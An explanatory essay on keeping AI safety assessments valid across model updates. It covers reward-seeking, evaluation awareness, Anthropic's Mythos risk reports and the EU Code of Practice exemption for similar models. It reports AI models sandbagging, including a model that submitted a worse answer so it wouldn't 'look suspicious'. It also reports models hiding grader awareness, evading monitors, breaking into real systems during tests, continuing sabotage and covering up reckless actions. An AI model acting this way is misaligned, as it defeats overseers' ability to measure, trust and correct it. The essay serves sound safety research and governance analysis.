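Suppose, for example, that a model gets 1,000 rounds of training. If every round involves the same kind of task, a habit that suits only that task and the habit of working out what the grader rewards both get 1,000 rounds of practice. If the rounds are split equally among 50 kinds of task, each specialised habit gets only 20 rounds, while working out what the grader rewards still gets 1,000. In the mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the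 training is varied enough.

This would be awkward for developers, because more variety is the usual remedy when a model learns the wrong thing. In a well-known example, a program learned to run to the right end of a game level instead of looking for the coin it was rewarded for collecting, because the coin was always at that end. Moving the coin around separates running right from looking for the coin, but not looking for the coin from looking for whatever earns reward, since the reward moves with the coin. The o3 experiment doesn't test the hypothesis, because nobody trained a comparable version on less varied tasks.

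Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could favour, and considers it far from certain that any will arise. One possible safeguard is inoculation prompting, which explicitly permits an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model doesn't learn it as a way of defying its instructions. A helpful model then loses less by following the instructions honestly. Højmark and colleagues consider this a partial remedy that can still have unwanted effects elsewhere.

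### Recognising a test

A model might also behave well in safety tests because it recognises them, and behave worse in ordinary use. If an update makes the model better at recognising tests, its test results can improve while its behaviour outside them gets worse.

Suppose neither the old version nor the new one misbehaves when it recognises a test. The old version recognises 10% of tests and misbehaves in 10% of the others, so its measured rate is 9%. The new version recognises 60% and misbehaves in 15% of the others, so its measured rate is 6%. The update appears to have cut misbehaviour by a third, but if neither version mistakes ordinary use for a test, the rate in ordinary use has risen from 10% to 15%.

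OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for reasoning about oversight or feedback that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. The term covers more than recognising a safety test and behaving better because of it. A model may reason about whether it is in training, in a test or in use without reaching a conclusion, or it may detect a grader without acting on it. Evidence that a model has detected a grader therefore doesn't by itself establish that the grader changed its behaviour.

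The model doesn't always reveal this awareness in what it writes. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, an early and a late version of o3 mentioned the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. So in at least some transcripts, the model acted with the grader in mind without mentioning it.

Højmark and colleagues summarise some of what Anthropic found when it looked inside its own models for unspoken awareness. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the model's activations detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes sampled, including episodes where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. The 5% figure is uncertain because the monitor may miss some cases and raise false alarms in others.

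Anthropic used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, and found that Claude Fable 5 distinguished internally between tasks whose scoring was easy to exploit and tasks whose scoring was harder to exploit. This distinction and the model's unspoken reasoning about graders both grew during training. A reviewer comparing an early version with a late one would see the change in the activations even if the two gave similar answers.

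Anthropic then suppressed the internal signal for the grader while the model worked. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is better evidence than the probes alone, since a signal can be present in the activations without affecting anything. The change indicates that the signal, or something closely tied to it, was affecting what the model did.

It's still not clear what part the signal plays. It may also carry useful information about the task, such as which requirements matter, so suppressing it could make the model worse at the task rather than less approval-seeking. Changing activations can also disrupt a model more generally. A useful control is to push the activations equally far in random directions and see whether the reward falls as much. It would also help to know which answers lost reward, because the fall would be an improvement if most of them had exploited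 the scoring.

A model that knows it may be checked can also look weaker than it is. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model once gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". If a new version did this regularly, comparing scores could show no gain in ability even if the gain was large. That error would be serious for a developer who uses such scores to decide how closely to guard a model.

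### When a changed mechanism doesn't matter

A change in mechanism can be an improvement. Suppose a company retrains the pneumonia classifier so that its predictions depend on the lungs instead of on which hospital took the X-ray. Its sensitivity on X-rays from the original hospitals might stay the same, while it becomes much more useful everywhere else. A rule that rejected every update with a new mechanism would reject this one. Developers also try to make broad changes of this kind deliberately. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on realistic situations in fields such as health and education, rewarding truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk, to study whether the good behaviour would carry over to situations outside the training.

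A model that aims to please its grader may still be harmless in many uses. If it sorts photographs and someone accurately checks every result, pleasing the grader and helping the user require the same work. The motive matters more when a model works unsupervised for long periods, or when its grader can be fooled. A reviewer can reasonably put more effort into finding the motive of a programming agent with access to a company's servers than of a photo sorter.

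There are also requirements for which the mechanism doesn't matter. If a proof shows that the controller's output stays below 1.0 on every permitted input, it makes no difference whether the controller is responding to an obstacle or to the test track, because the proof also covers the permitted inputs that weren't tested. The mechanism can still affect what happens after the next update, since two models with identical outputs may respond differently to the same further training. If the requirement concerns only outputs, it is enough to prove it again for the updated controller.

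## Anthropic's risk reports, updated model by model

Nobody can prove that a large language model meets a safety requirement the way a computer can for a small controller, so its developer has to argue from weaker evidence. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power call such an argument a safety case. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define it as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. It consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. For example, the claim might be that a model can't help anyone build a weapon, and the evidence might be that experts tried to get such help and failed. The argument would have to explain why a real attacker wouldn't do better than the experts.

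A safety case for an aircraft stays largely valid until someone changes the design, whereas an AI model changes every time developers retrain it. Lee and colleagues add that developers often argue that a new system is "no worse than baseline" when nobody has formally certified the baseline.

### Which parts of a safety case survive retraining

Under current practice, a developer would redo the whole safety case after any retraining. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) want the effort to be proportionate to the change. They took the idea from transfer learning, in which a developer retrains some layers of a network and leaves the rest alone. In transfer assurance, the developer reassesses some parts of the safety case and keeps the rest fixed.

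The developer first builds a full case for the original model and looks through it for assumptions that could stop being true. A monitor then checks each one. In an example from Picardi and colleagues, the case for a speech recogniser depends on the speaker being an adult, because the training data contained only adult voices. A monitor should therefore raise an alarm when the speaker isn't an adult. People then have to judge what the alarm means for the case. They may restrict the system to adults, which leaves the model unchanged, or retrain the model and redo the affected parts of the case.

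Suppose they retrain it on children's voices as well. They can probably reuse the analysis of what could go wrong when the system mishears an adult, but not the test results for adults, because the retraining may have made the model worse at understanding them. Picardi and colleagues themselves warn that even small changes in the data can have unpredictable effects. Much of the work saved therefore has to come from reusing the analysis rather than the test results.

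A case can also fail when the model hasn't changed. In another of their examples, an object classifier is right 87% of the time and encounters a certain kind of object once every ten hours, so it makes a mistake about once every 77 hours. If such objects become ten times as common, it makes a mistake about every eight hours, with the same weights and accuracy.

### The evidence on Mythos Preview

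Anthropic publishes safety cases for its models and updates them between full reports. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6. In April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that it gave only to selected partners, and published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Anthropic is assessing the risk that a model with access to an organisation's systems misuses that access in a way that makes serious harm more likely later, for example by altering the results of safety research. The model would have to attempt this and succeed, so Anthropic assesses separately whether it would try and whether it would succeed.

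Some of the evidence comes from earlier models. Anthropic believes that Opus 4.6 and its predecessors were too bad at concealment to hide harmful goals reliably across a huge number of conversations. No warning signs appeared after their release, so the company infers that they had no such goals and that its training process doesn't tend to produce them. It also relies on experiments in which it tried to create misaligned models and found that small changes to its normal training didn't readily produce subtle misalignment. But those experiments used versions of Claude Sonnet 4, a much weaker model.

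Other tests compared Mythos Preview with earlier models. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret task without a monitor noticing. When reasoning at length, earlier models almost never succeeded, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. Mythos Preview was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret through a long conversation. An outside partner had an early version of Mythos Preview take over a research project in which someone had already begun small acts of sabotage, and it was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran similar tests on several models. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, none of them sabotaged research unprompted, but the results of the continuation tests "warrant close attention".

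Anthropic also did a lot of new testing. It checked whether any training tasks rewarded power-seeking, monitored the model's behaviour during training and when staff used it, and audited the finished model. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to get past the monitoring of staff use. The best attack went undetected almost every time, though Anthropic thinks the model is unlikely to find such a weakness without being told about it.

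Anthropic gives three reasons for trusting the training process and ranks experience with earlier models last. It also gives this reason less weight than before, because capability jumped more than it did between previous releases. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* calls the argument weak and notes that Anthropic admits this.

A comparison with Opus 4.6 also can't isolate faults that both models share. In about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error gave the scoring code access to the model's private reasoning, which may have affected the model's ability to keep secrets in that reasoning. The same error affected the training of Opus 4.6.

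### Why a better-behaved model can be riskier

Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released. These statements are compatible, because an alignment test measures how often a model misbehaves in given situations. The risk also depends on how many such situations arise and how much the model can do in them:

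expected harm = tasks × rate of harmful attempts × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the old model does 10,000 tasks without supervision, attempts something harmful in one of every 1,000, and succeeds in 10% of those attempts, for a total of one harmful success. The new model attempts something harmful in only one of every 5,000 tasks, but people trust it with 100,000 unsupervised tasks and its greater skill raises its success rate to 30%, so the total rises to six. A comparison of alignment scores would show only the 80% fall in the rate of attempts.

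Anthropic compares Mythos Preview to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the expert for harder climbs. Its staff gave the model more access and less supervision than earlier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* objects that climbers choose their risks, while most people affected by AI are more like passengers on a plane. That is a fair criticism of the analogy, but a more careful model can still pose more risk if people give it more access and less supervision.

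### Would the assessment have found a problem?

Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk". This assumes that its alignment assessment would probably have detected a model that coherently pursued harmful goals. Redwood Research disputes that assumption because it considers current assessments weaker evidence. Redwood doesn't think the assessments matter much yet, since models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a reply.

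The evidence in Anthropic's update is mixed. In earlier exercises, the company's audit methods usually found deliberately misaligned models. All four misaligned versions of Sonnet 4 scored worse than their normal counterparts, and the audits identified three sabotaging models based on Sonnet 4.5 without flagging either of the two harmless ones. But the audit missed the most recent test model, which put bugs into code only after several sessions with the same memory file. Anthropic's monitoring did catch the bugs. The company argues that a real model with this flaw would do no harm unless staff began using it in a way that triggered the behaviour. Adding a new tool could lead to such use without any change to the weights.

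A more worrying failure involved Mythos Preview itself. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an early version passed a 24-hour alignment review before the company gave staff access on 24 February. Once staff were using it, the model made reckless attempts to get around obstacles and, in rare cases, seemed to cover them up. Anthropic later acknowledged that when it first deployed the model internally, it had not been aware of "the level of risk that the model posed". It added training tasks that penalised such behaviour, and all the severe incidents that it knew of involved versions that predated its most effective fixes.

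*nostalgebraist's shortform* argues about Claude 4 that if a developer keeps retraining a model until it passes an assessment, the pass is no longer clear evidence of alignment. Anthropic's procedure for Mythos Preview partly meets this objection, because Anthropic doesn't train on its audits or monitors. When one of them reveals a problem, Anthropic builds a separate test for that problem and trains on a different kind of data from the test or the audits and monitors. The audits still influence which problems get fixed, so they aren't fully independent of the training.

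Anthropic describes its sources of evidence as "often independent", and their combined strength depends heavily on that independence. If three independent checks each miss 10% of misaligned models, only one such model in 1,000 gets past all three. But if 5% of misaligned models can hide their goals well enough to fool every check, at least 50 in 1,000 do. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a misaligned model would pass all the evaluations by using fairly simple strategies if it arrived at them undetected during training, though he accepts Anthropic's view of Mythos.

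### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 concentrates on Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a stronger unreleased model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk because of recent cybersecurity incidents. The first verdict in the table comes from *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025).

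| Date | Most capable models covered | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | very low |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | very low, but higher than before |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | low |

Without numbers, nobody outside the company can tell how much the risk rose in April, when the label stayed the same, or how much further it could rise before "low" stopped being accurate. The verdicts also differ slightly in scope. The April update considered six ways a model could cause harm, while the August report considered eight, adding interference with other AI developers and with governments.

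In February, the earlier models' record came first in the case. By August, it was one of four arguments for a narrower claim, that Mythos 5 and Model 2 are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both widespread and undetected. The blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the argument from this record depends on models being bad at evading oversight. If they were good at it, the lack of warning signs would mean little.

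Anthropic's case relies heavily on this claim. Anthropic argues that the expected harm from known faults is low and that it would probably contain that harm. It is only somewhat confident of containing the harm from widespread hidden misalignment, so there its case depends mainly on such misalignment being unlikely. One of the other three arguments has also weakened. Anthropic had found that severe misalignment was hard to produce by accident, but became less confident of this after the break-in at Hugging Face.

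Model 2 was a smaller step than Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic called it a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Experience with its predecessor should therefore be more relevant to Model 2 than experience with Opus 4.6 was to Mythos Preview. But that experience was short, since even Mythos Preview had been in staff use for less than five months by 15 July, when the report's coverage of Anthropic's models ends.

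METR's review of this part of the report couldn't add much independent evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes itself as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but asked for no redactions.

### How much a clean record is worth

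The record of the earlier models was incomplete. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during three security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January, that was discovered only in August. In April, when Anthropic cited the lack of warning signs, its files already contained evidence of this break-in that it had not found.

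This doesn't refute the April argument, which concerned coherent harmful goals in models after release. The break-in happened during a test, and the model had been told it was in a simulation. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. But the incident does show that a clean record depends on how hard someone has looked. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* criticizes Anthropic's models for sloppy work and overstated results, and suggests that these problems may show up more on tasks that are hard to check.

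Even a perfect record covers only a few models. Millions of good conversations with one model are strong evidence about that model, but they are only one case of what the training process tends to produce. If ten models in a row were sound, the share of unsound ones could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. This figure assumes that the ten models are independent. Anthropic's are not, because new models learn partly from their predecessors' transcripts, which makes the next model more likely to resemble the last one, including in any undetected fault.

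After a large jump in capability, the main doubt is whether the record applies at all. Let s be the probability that it does, r the risk of hidden misalignment if it does, and b the risk if it doesn't. Then

risk = s × r + (1 − s) × b.

Suppose r is 1% and b is 10%. If the new model is much like the old ones and s is 0.9, the risk is 1.9%. If the jump lowers s to 0.5, the risk is 5.5%. More good conversations with the old models would help very little, because the risk would be 5% even if r were zero. Only evidence about the new model can lower b. The numbers are invented, but the example supports Anthropic's decision to give the record less weight and run new tests on Mythos Preview.

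A record of faults is more useful, because a fault in earlier models is a good reason to test the next one for it, while the absence of a fault is a much weaker reason to skip the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and notes that earlier system cards had described both. Mythos 5 showed similar problems in a separate test by the UK AISI. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

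### Models that an earlier report already covers

Anthropic has also applied an existing safety case to a later model. The pilot report of October 2025 mainly used evidence about Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic (2025) wrote it to also cover later models with similar capabilities and risks. It therefore left out most of what the company had learned about Opus 4 after release, and it listed the conditions a later model would have to meet. Opus 4.1 met these conditions and didn't need a separate risk report, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not meet them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists this extension to future models among Anthropic's claims.

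Mythos Preview was too different for that, but Anthropic treated it as similar to earlier models in one area, known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic judged that it was more capable there but had an "effectively similar" profile for the purposes of the overall risk assessment. The company still ran expert tests and trials of how much the model could help people. The judgement of similarity let Anthropic keep its earlier conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible.

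Anthropic's current policy requires a new discussion of risk when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the last risk report. This limits drift because the models used for comparison change only when a new report comes out, every three to six months.

But this requirement depends on capability, and an update can make a model's behaviour much worse without making it more capable, as happened in the insecure-code experiments and with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Anthropic also runs alignment tests on new models, which might catch such a change, but these tests are getting harder to interpret because newer models more often treat an audit as a test and act accordingly. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a rise from 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5 to 43% for Mythos 5.2.

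## The European rule for models similar to one already assessed

Anthropic writes its own policy on when a new model needs a new discussion of risk. The European Union has a more detailed test for when one model's assessment can partly replace another's. The test is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

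The Act imposes its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", meaning their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. The provider, usually the company that developed the model, must then evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

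Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while other companies have to show it another way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later, according to its *General FAQ*.

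The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter. Before releasing a model, a signatory must identify its systemic risks, analyse each one, decide whether they are acceptable and, if they aren't, add safeguards and repeat the process. It must also send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Code suggests giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Repeating this process for every small variant of a model would be expensive, so Appendix 2 allows a shorter one for a "similarly safe or safer model".

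### The conditions for an exemption

The test applies to each systemic risk separately, so a model might qualify for the shortcut on cyberattacks and still need a full assessment for manipulation. Every signatory must consider any systemic risks it identifies, as well as these four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

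The provider first chooses a safe reference model. This model must either have completed the full assessment, with its risks judged acceptable and its report delivered to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter's publication. The provider must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes that a provider has this knowledge of its own models. To use another company's model, the provider would need all the information required to assess it in full, of which the weights are only one part. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

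The new model must then meet three conditions:

1. The provider has looked for systemic risks and doesn't foresee any materially different way for this one to arise than with the reference.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk. The provider may disregard a negligible margin of error, and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
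3. The provider knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies ("propensities") or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

The provider must allow for uncertainty with a "sufficiently wide safety margin", but the Code gives no number. Suppose the old and new models each answer 60% of 400 hacking questions correctly. If the results are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends almost 7 percentage points either way, so the new model could be noticeably better at hacking despite the equal scores. With 10,000 questions, the interval shrinks to about 1.4 points either way. A provider with only the shorter test could require the new model to score at least 7 points lower than the old one.

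### What the provider can skip

The most important exemption is from independent external evaluation. External evaluators normally have to test a model in addition to the company's own staff, but the provider doesn't need them for a risk on which the new model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. It also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release to study that risk. A similarly safe or safer model doesn't need a public summary of its Model Report. If it qualifies on every identified risk, the provider can also skip the report updates that the Code otherwise requires every six months for a company's most capable models.

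The provider still has to identify risks, run the benchmarks, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. In the Model Report, it must justify its claim that the reference model and the new model each meet their conditions. The AI Office therefore sees the argument for an exemption even when the public does not see it.

It is less clear how much internal testing the provider can skip. No clause expressly waives the provider's own evaluations, but Appendix 2 mentions "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, and signatories don't have to repeat earlier work that is still appropriate. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, interprets this as allowing lighter evaluations that confirm the model "remains within established bounds", though METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the Code. Campos (2025),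 in *The EU Code of Practice*, says that if Anthropic trained its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together, showed that Opus was safe and gave the other two similar safeguards, it would have very little left to do for Sonnet and Haiku.

### A smaller sibling and a fine-tune

In a hypothetical case, a company has fully assessed a model called Large. It then trains another model, Small, on the same data with the same safeguards, and separately fine-tunes Large on ordinary customer-service conversations. The company wants to use Large as the reference for both new models when assessing the risk of cyberattacks.

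| Measurement | Large | Small | Fine-tuned Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 80% | 68% | 80% |
| Hacking ability | 60% | 41% | 60% |
| Refusal of harmful hacking requests | 95% | 94% | 76% |

The shortcut is meant for models like Small, whose scores are well below Large's. The benchmarks would have exposed an unexpected improvement in hacking. The company still has to consider how Small will be released and used. If anyone can download Small's weights, attackers could strip out the safeguards, which they couldn't do with Large. If Small's low price attracts a hundred times as many users, the total harm could rise even though each user gets less help. The Code lists both the release method and the number of users as possible sources of risk, so a careful provider would consider them under the first and third conditions.

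The fine-tuned model has the same benchmark scores as Large, but it complies with 24% of harmful hacking requests instead of 5%. It meets the second condition, which covers only abilities. Whether it fails the third depends on whether the company has tested refusals, because without the figures in the last row the company wouldn't know of a difference in tendencies that could clearly increase the risk.

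The company might still be at fault. Researchers have shown that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so the AI Office could argue that the increase was foreseeable. The Code also tells providers to consider tendencies such as deception and power-seeking when they identify risks, but providers can do this without measuring them. Appendix 2 has a benchmark for abilities but none for tendencies, and it removes the outside evaluators who might have run the missing test. How serious this gap is depends largely on the unsettled question about internal testing, because the Code's normal evaluations cover tendencies and include open-ended searches for unexpected behaviour.

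A model that deliberately does badly on the benchmarks would also qualify more easily. The Code requires providers to run the benchmarks with methods that minimise the risk of such deception, but those methods may not always work, and a falsely low score would lead to less scrutiny.

### Chains, older models and lost references

In American medical-device law, a device cleared by comparison with an earlier one can become the reference for the next. The Code seems to prevent such chains. If the developer skips part of the full assessment for Small because it is similar to Large, Small hasn't completed that assessment and so can't serve as the reference for a third model. The third model would have to be compared with Large or another fully assessed model.

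This is an interpretation, since Appendix 2 doesn't expressly ban chains. A provider could argue that it completed Small's assessment by doing everything the Code required for that model. The appendix's wording counts against this, because if an exempted model loses its reference, the provider may have to complete the parts it skipped, which implies that they were still incomplete.

Even without chains, the provider can choose which reference model to use, because Appendix 2 does not require the newest or the safest one. If versions 1 and 2 have both passed a full assessment, version 3 could qualify by comparison with version 1 despite being worse than version 2. The first-version rule in the simulations by Feng and colleagues had the same weakness.

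The route for older models is harder to defend as a safety argument. A model released before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment under the Code. The experts who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models subject to the systemic-risk duties, and all three were already available by that date. If a new model is no more dangerous than one of these, it may add little to the risk the public already faces. But this comparison doesn't show that the older model was safe, and neither do the other conditions for a reference.

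The problem should shrink with time. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act, including its risk assessment where that applies. New flagship models will also tend to score higher than the old reference models and so fail the second condition. The route will probably matter longest for small, cheap models.

Some companies want to make a looser comparison through "marginal-risk" clauses in their safety policies, which may let them go ahead with more capable models because a competitor has already released something potentially unsafe. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office said companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Appendix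 2 is stricter, because a provider can't use a model as a reference at all if it has reason to think the model is unacceptably risky.

A reference model can lose its status, for example if someone discovers a hidden fault in it. The provider then has six months to find another suitable reference or to treat the dependent model as subject to the whole Code, including the assessment steps it skipped. Six months is a long time when companies sometimes update their models within weeks, but other parts of the Code may require faster action. A serious incident involving the reference can oblige the provider to update the dependent model's report within a "reasonable" time, and if the risks are unacceptable, the provider must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary.

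Switching to another reference model may not help if the model being assessed shares the original reference's fault. Suppose Small learned from Large's outputs and the company finds a backdoor in Large. Small might score below some third model on every benchmark, but the company has a specific reason to suspect a backdoor in Small too, and it can't ignore that under the third condition.

### When a provider changes its own model

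The Commission considers a model to begin with its first large training run and to remain the same model whatever the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release. Under the glossary in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, comparisons in Appendix 2 are between single versions. A provider could therefore apparently apply the test to two versions of what the Commission considers one model.

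Measure 7.6, the main rule for such updates, requires the provider to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the risks. The cause can be further training that changed the model's abilities or tendencies, new tools, more computing power for each answer, or a change in how people use the model. It can also be a serious incident or a better evaluation method. If the provider changed the model deliberately, it must finish the full assessment and update the report before releasing the change. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time" to do so.

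Measure 7.6 covers changes in tendencies as well as abilities, so it could apply to an update like the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, if the change affected a systemic risk. But the testers' vague unease about that model might not have counted as reasonable grounds.

As written, the rule handles drift fairly well, because the provider has to ask whether its original justification still holds rather than whether the latest version resembles the one before it. Ten small changes therefore count together, if somebody keeps track of them. The six-monthly update of the report is a useful additional safeguard, but it applies only to a provider's most capable models. The provider can skip it if nothing has changed since the last report, if a more capable model will replace this one within a month, or if the similarly-safe exemption applies to every identified risk.

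### When another company makes the change

Many companies build products by fine-tuning a model that someone else developed. The European Commission considers such a company the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, this means the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

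The company's duties then mostly concern what it changed. It must document the modification and the new training data, but not the whole model again. But if the model has systemic risk, a company that modifies it heavily enough to become a provider must notify the Commission and take on the full duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Commission reasons that the original provider couldn't have foreseen the effect of such a large change.

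Very few fine-tunes come near the threshold. Training compute is roughly proportional to the model's size times the amount of training data, so for a given model, a fine-tune's share of the original compute depends mainly on how much data it uses. If a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), a fine-tune on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each uses 3 million tokens, or 0.00002% of the original amount. Reaching the one-third threshold would take 5 trillion. Yet Kaplan's medical fine-tune, also on 6,000 examples, weakened a small model's refusals.

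The Commission acknowledges that computing power is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. It chose the measure partly because companies can estimate it fairly easily, and it expects more modifications to cross the threshold in future. The threshold is also only indicative. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission will judge case by case whether a change is significant, so a small but dangerous fine-tune could in principle count. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's research centre, bases the decision on changes in behaviour. Behaviour is closer to what matters, but someone must test the modified model before anyone knows whether the duties apply.

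The same modification can fall above or below the threshold depending on what the company knows about the original model. If a company can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original took, it must use a third of the legal threshold instead, which for a model with systemic risk is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose the original took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the modification takes 5 × 10²⁴. A company that knows the first figure is far below its limit of 2 × 10²⁵, but without that figure it would exceed the substitute limit and become a provider. Successive modifications by different companies can also total more than a third of the original computing power without any one of them reaching a third, as when two companies each add 20%, for a total of 40%.

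Below the threshold, most of the responsibility for systemic risk stays with the original provider. Under the Code, that provider should have safeguards that hold up when people try to remove them by fine-tuning. This is reasonable to expect against deliberate attacks, but harder to achieve when a harmless-looking update has unexpected side effects, especially once anyone can download the weights.

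### Use so far

No provider appears to have announced that it has used the Appendix 2 exemption. This is weak evidence that none has, because providers that use it send their justification to the AI Office and don't need to publish a summary. Enforcement has also been mostly out of public view. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and plans to use its formal powers when those are insufficient.

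Public debate has mostly been about the Code as a whole. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) calls it a powerful incentive for companies to adopt measurably safer practices. Campos, founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, considers the Code a major success and presents the exemption as one of the clauses that keep it focused on the most advanced models.

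The drafters assumed that the safety chapter's duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. They want the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better one. If it doesn't, the AI Office will have many more models to supervise. Exemptions like this one will then become more attractive to everyone involved, and it will be more important for the AI Office to check the justifications for them.

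### Models that keep learning

All these rules assume that a provider can identify a version and say what changed. Oxford AIGI considers a model that keeps learning from its users after release, so its weights are never quite the same as those that evaluators tested. In one of its examples, a coding assistant refuses a risky request, and the user replies that they are a security professional. Such users are often telling the truth, so the assistant gradually learns to give in, without anyone attacking it or deciding to weaken its refusals.

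Measure 7.6 is poorly suited to a model that keeps learning after release. Its strictest requirement, a full assessment before release, applies to deliberate changes, and it is unclear whether a decision to let the model learn makes every later change deliberate. If it doesn't, the provider need not update its report until it notices that something has gone wrong. If each customer's copy learns separately, there may also be thousands of versions. The Code's assessment concentrates on the versions that are most advanced, most widely used or least protected, so a copy that changed for the worse at one company could easily go unnoticed.

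The Code requires providers to run lighter tests throughout a model's life, which they can schedule by time or by the amount of further training. To catch drift, they would have to compare the results with those of the version that passed the full assessment, because a drop of half a percentage point from the previous week would probably look like noise.

Testing more often is risky because a model that learns from everything it sees may also learn from the tests, so providers would have to keep test conversations out of its training. Oxford AIGI also suggests logging what the model learns and separating the parts that may change from those that produce safe behaviour, but it says none of its proposals is fully developed. In January 2026, it thought that continuous learning at scale was still some way off for the most advanced models.
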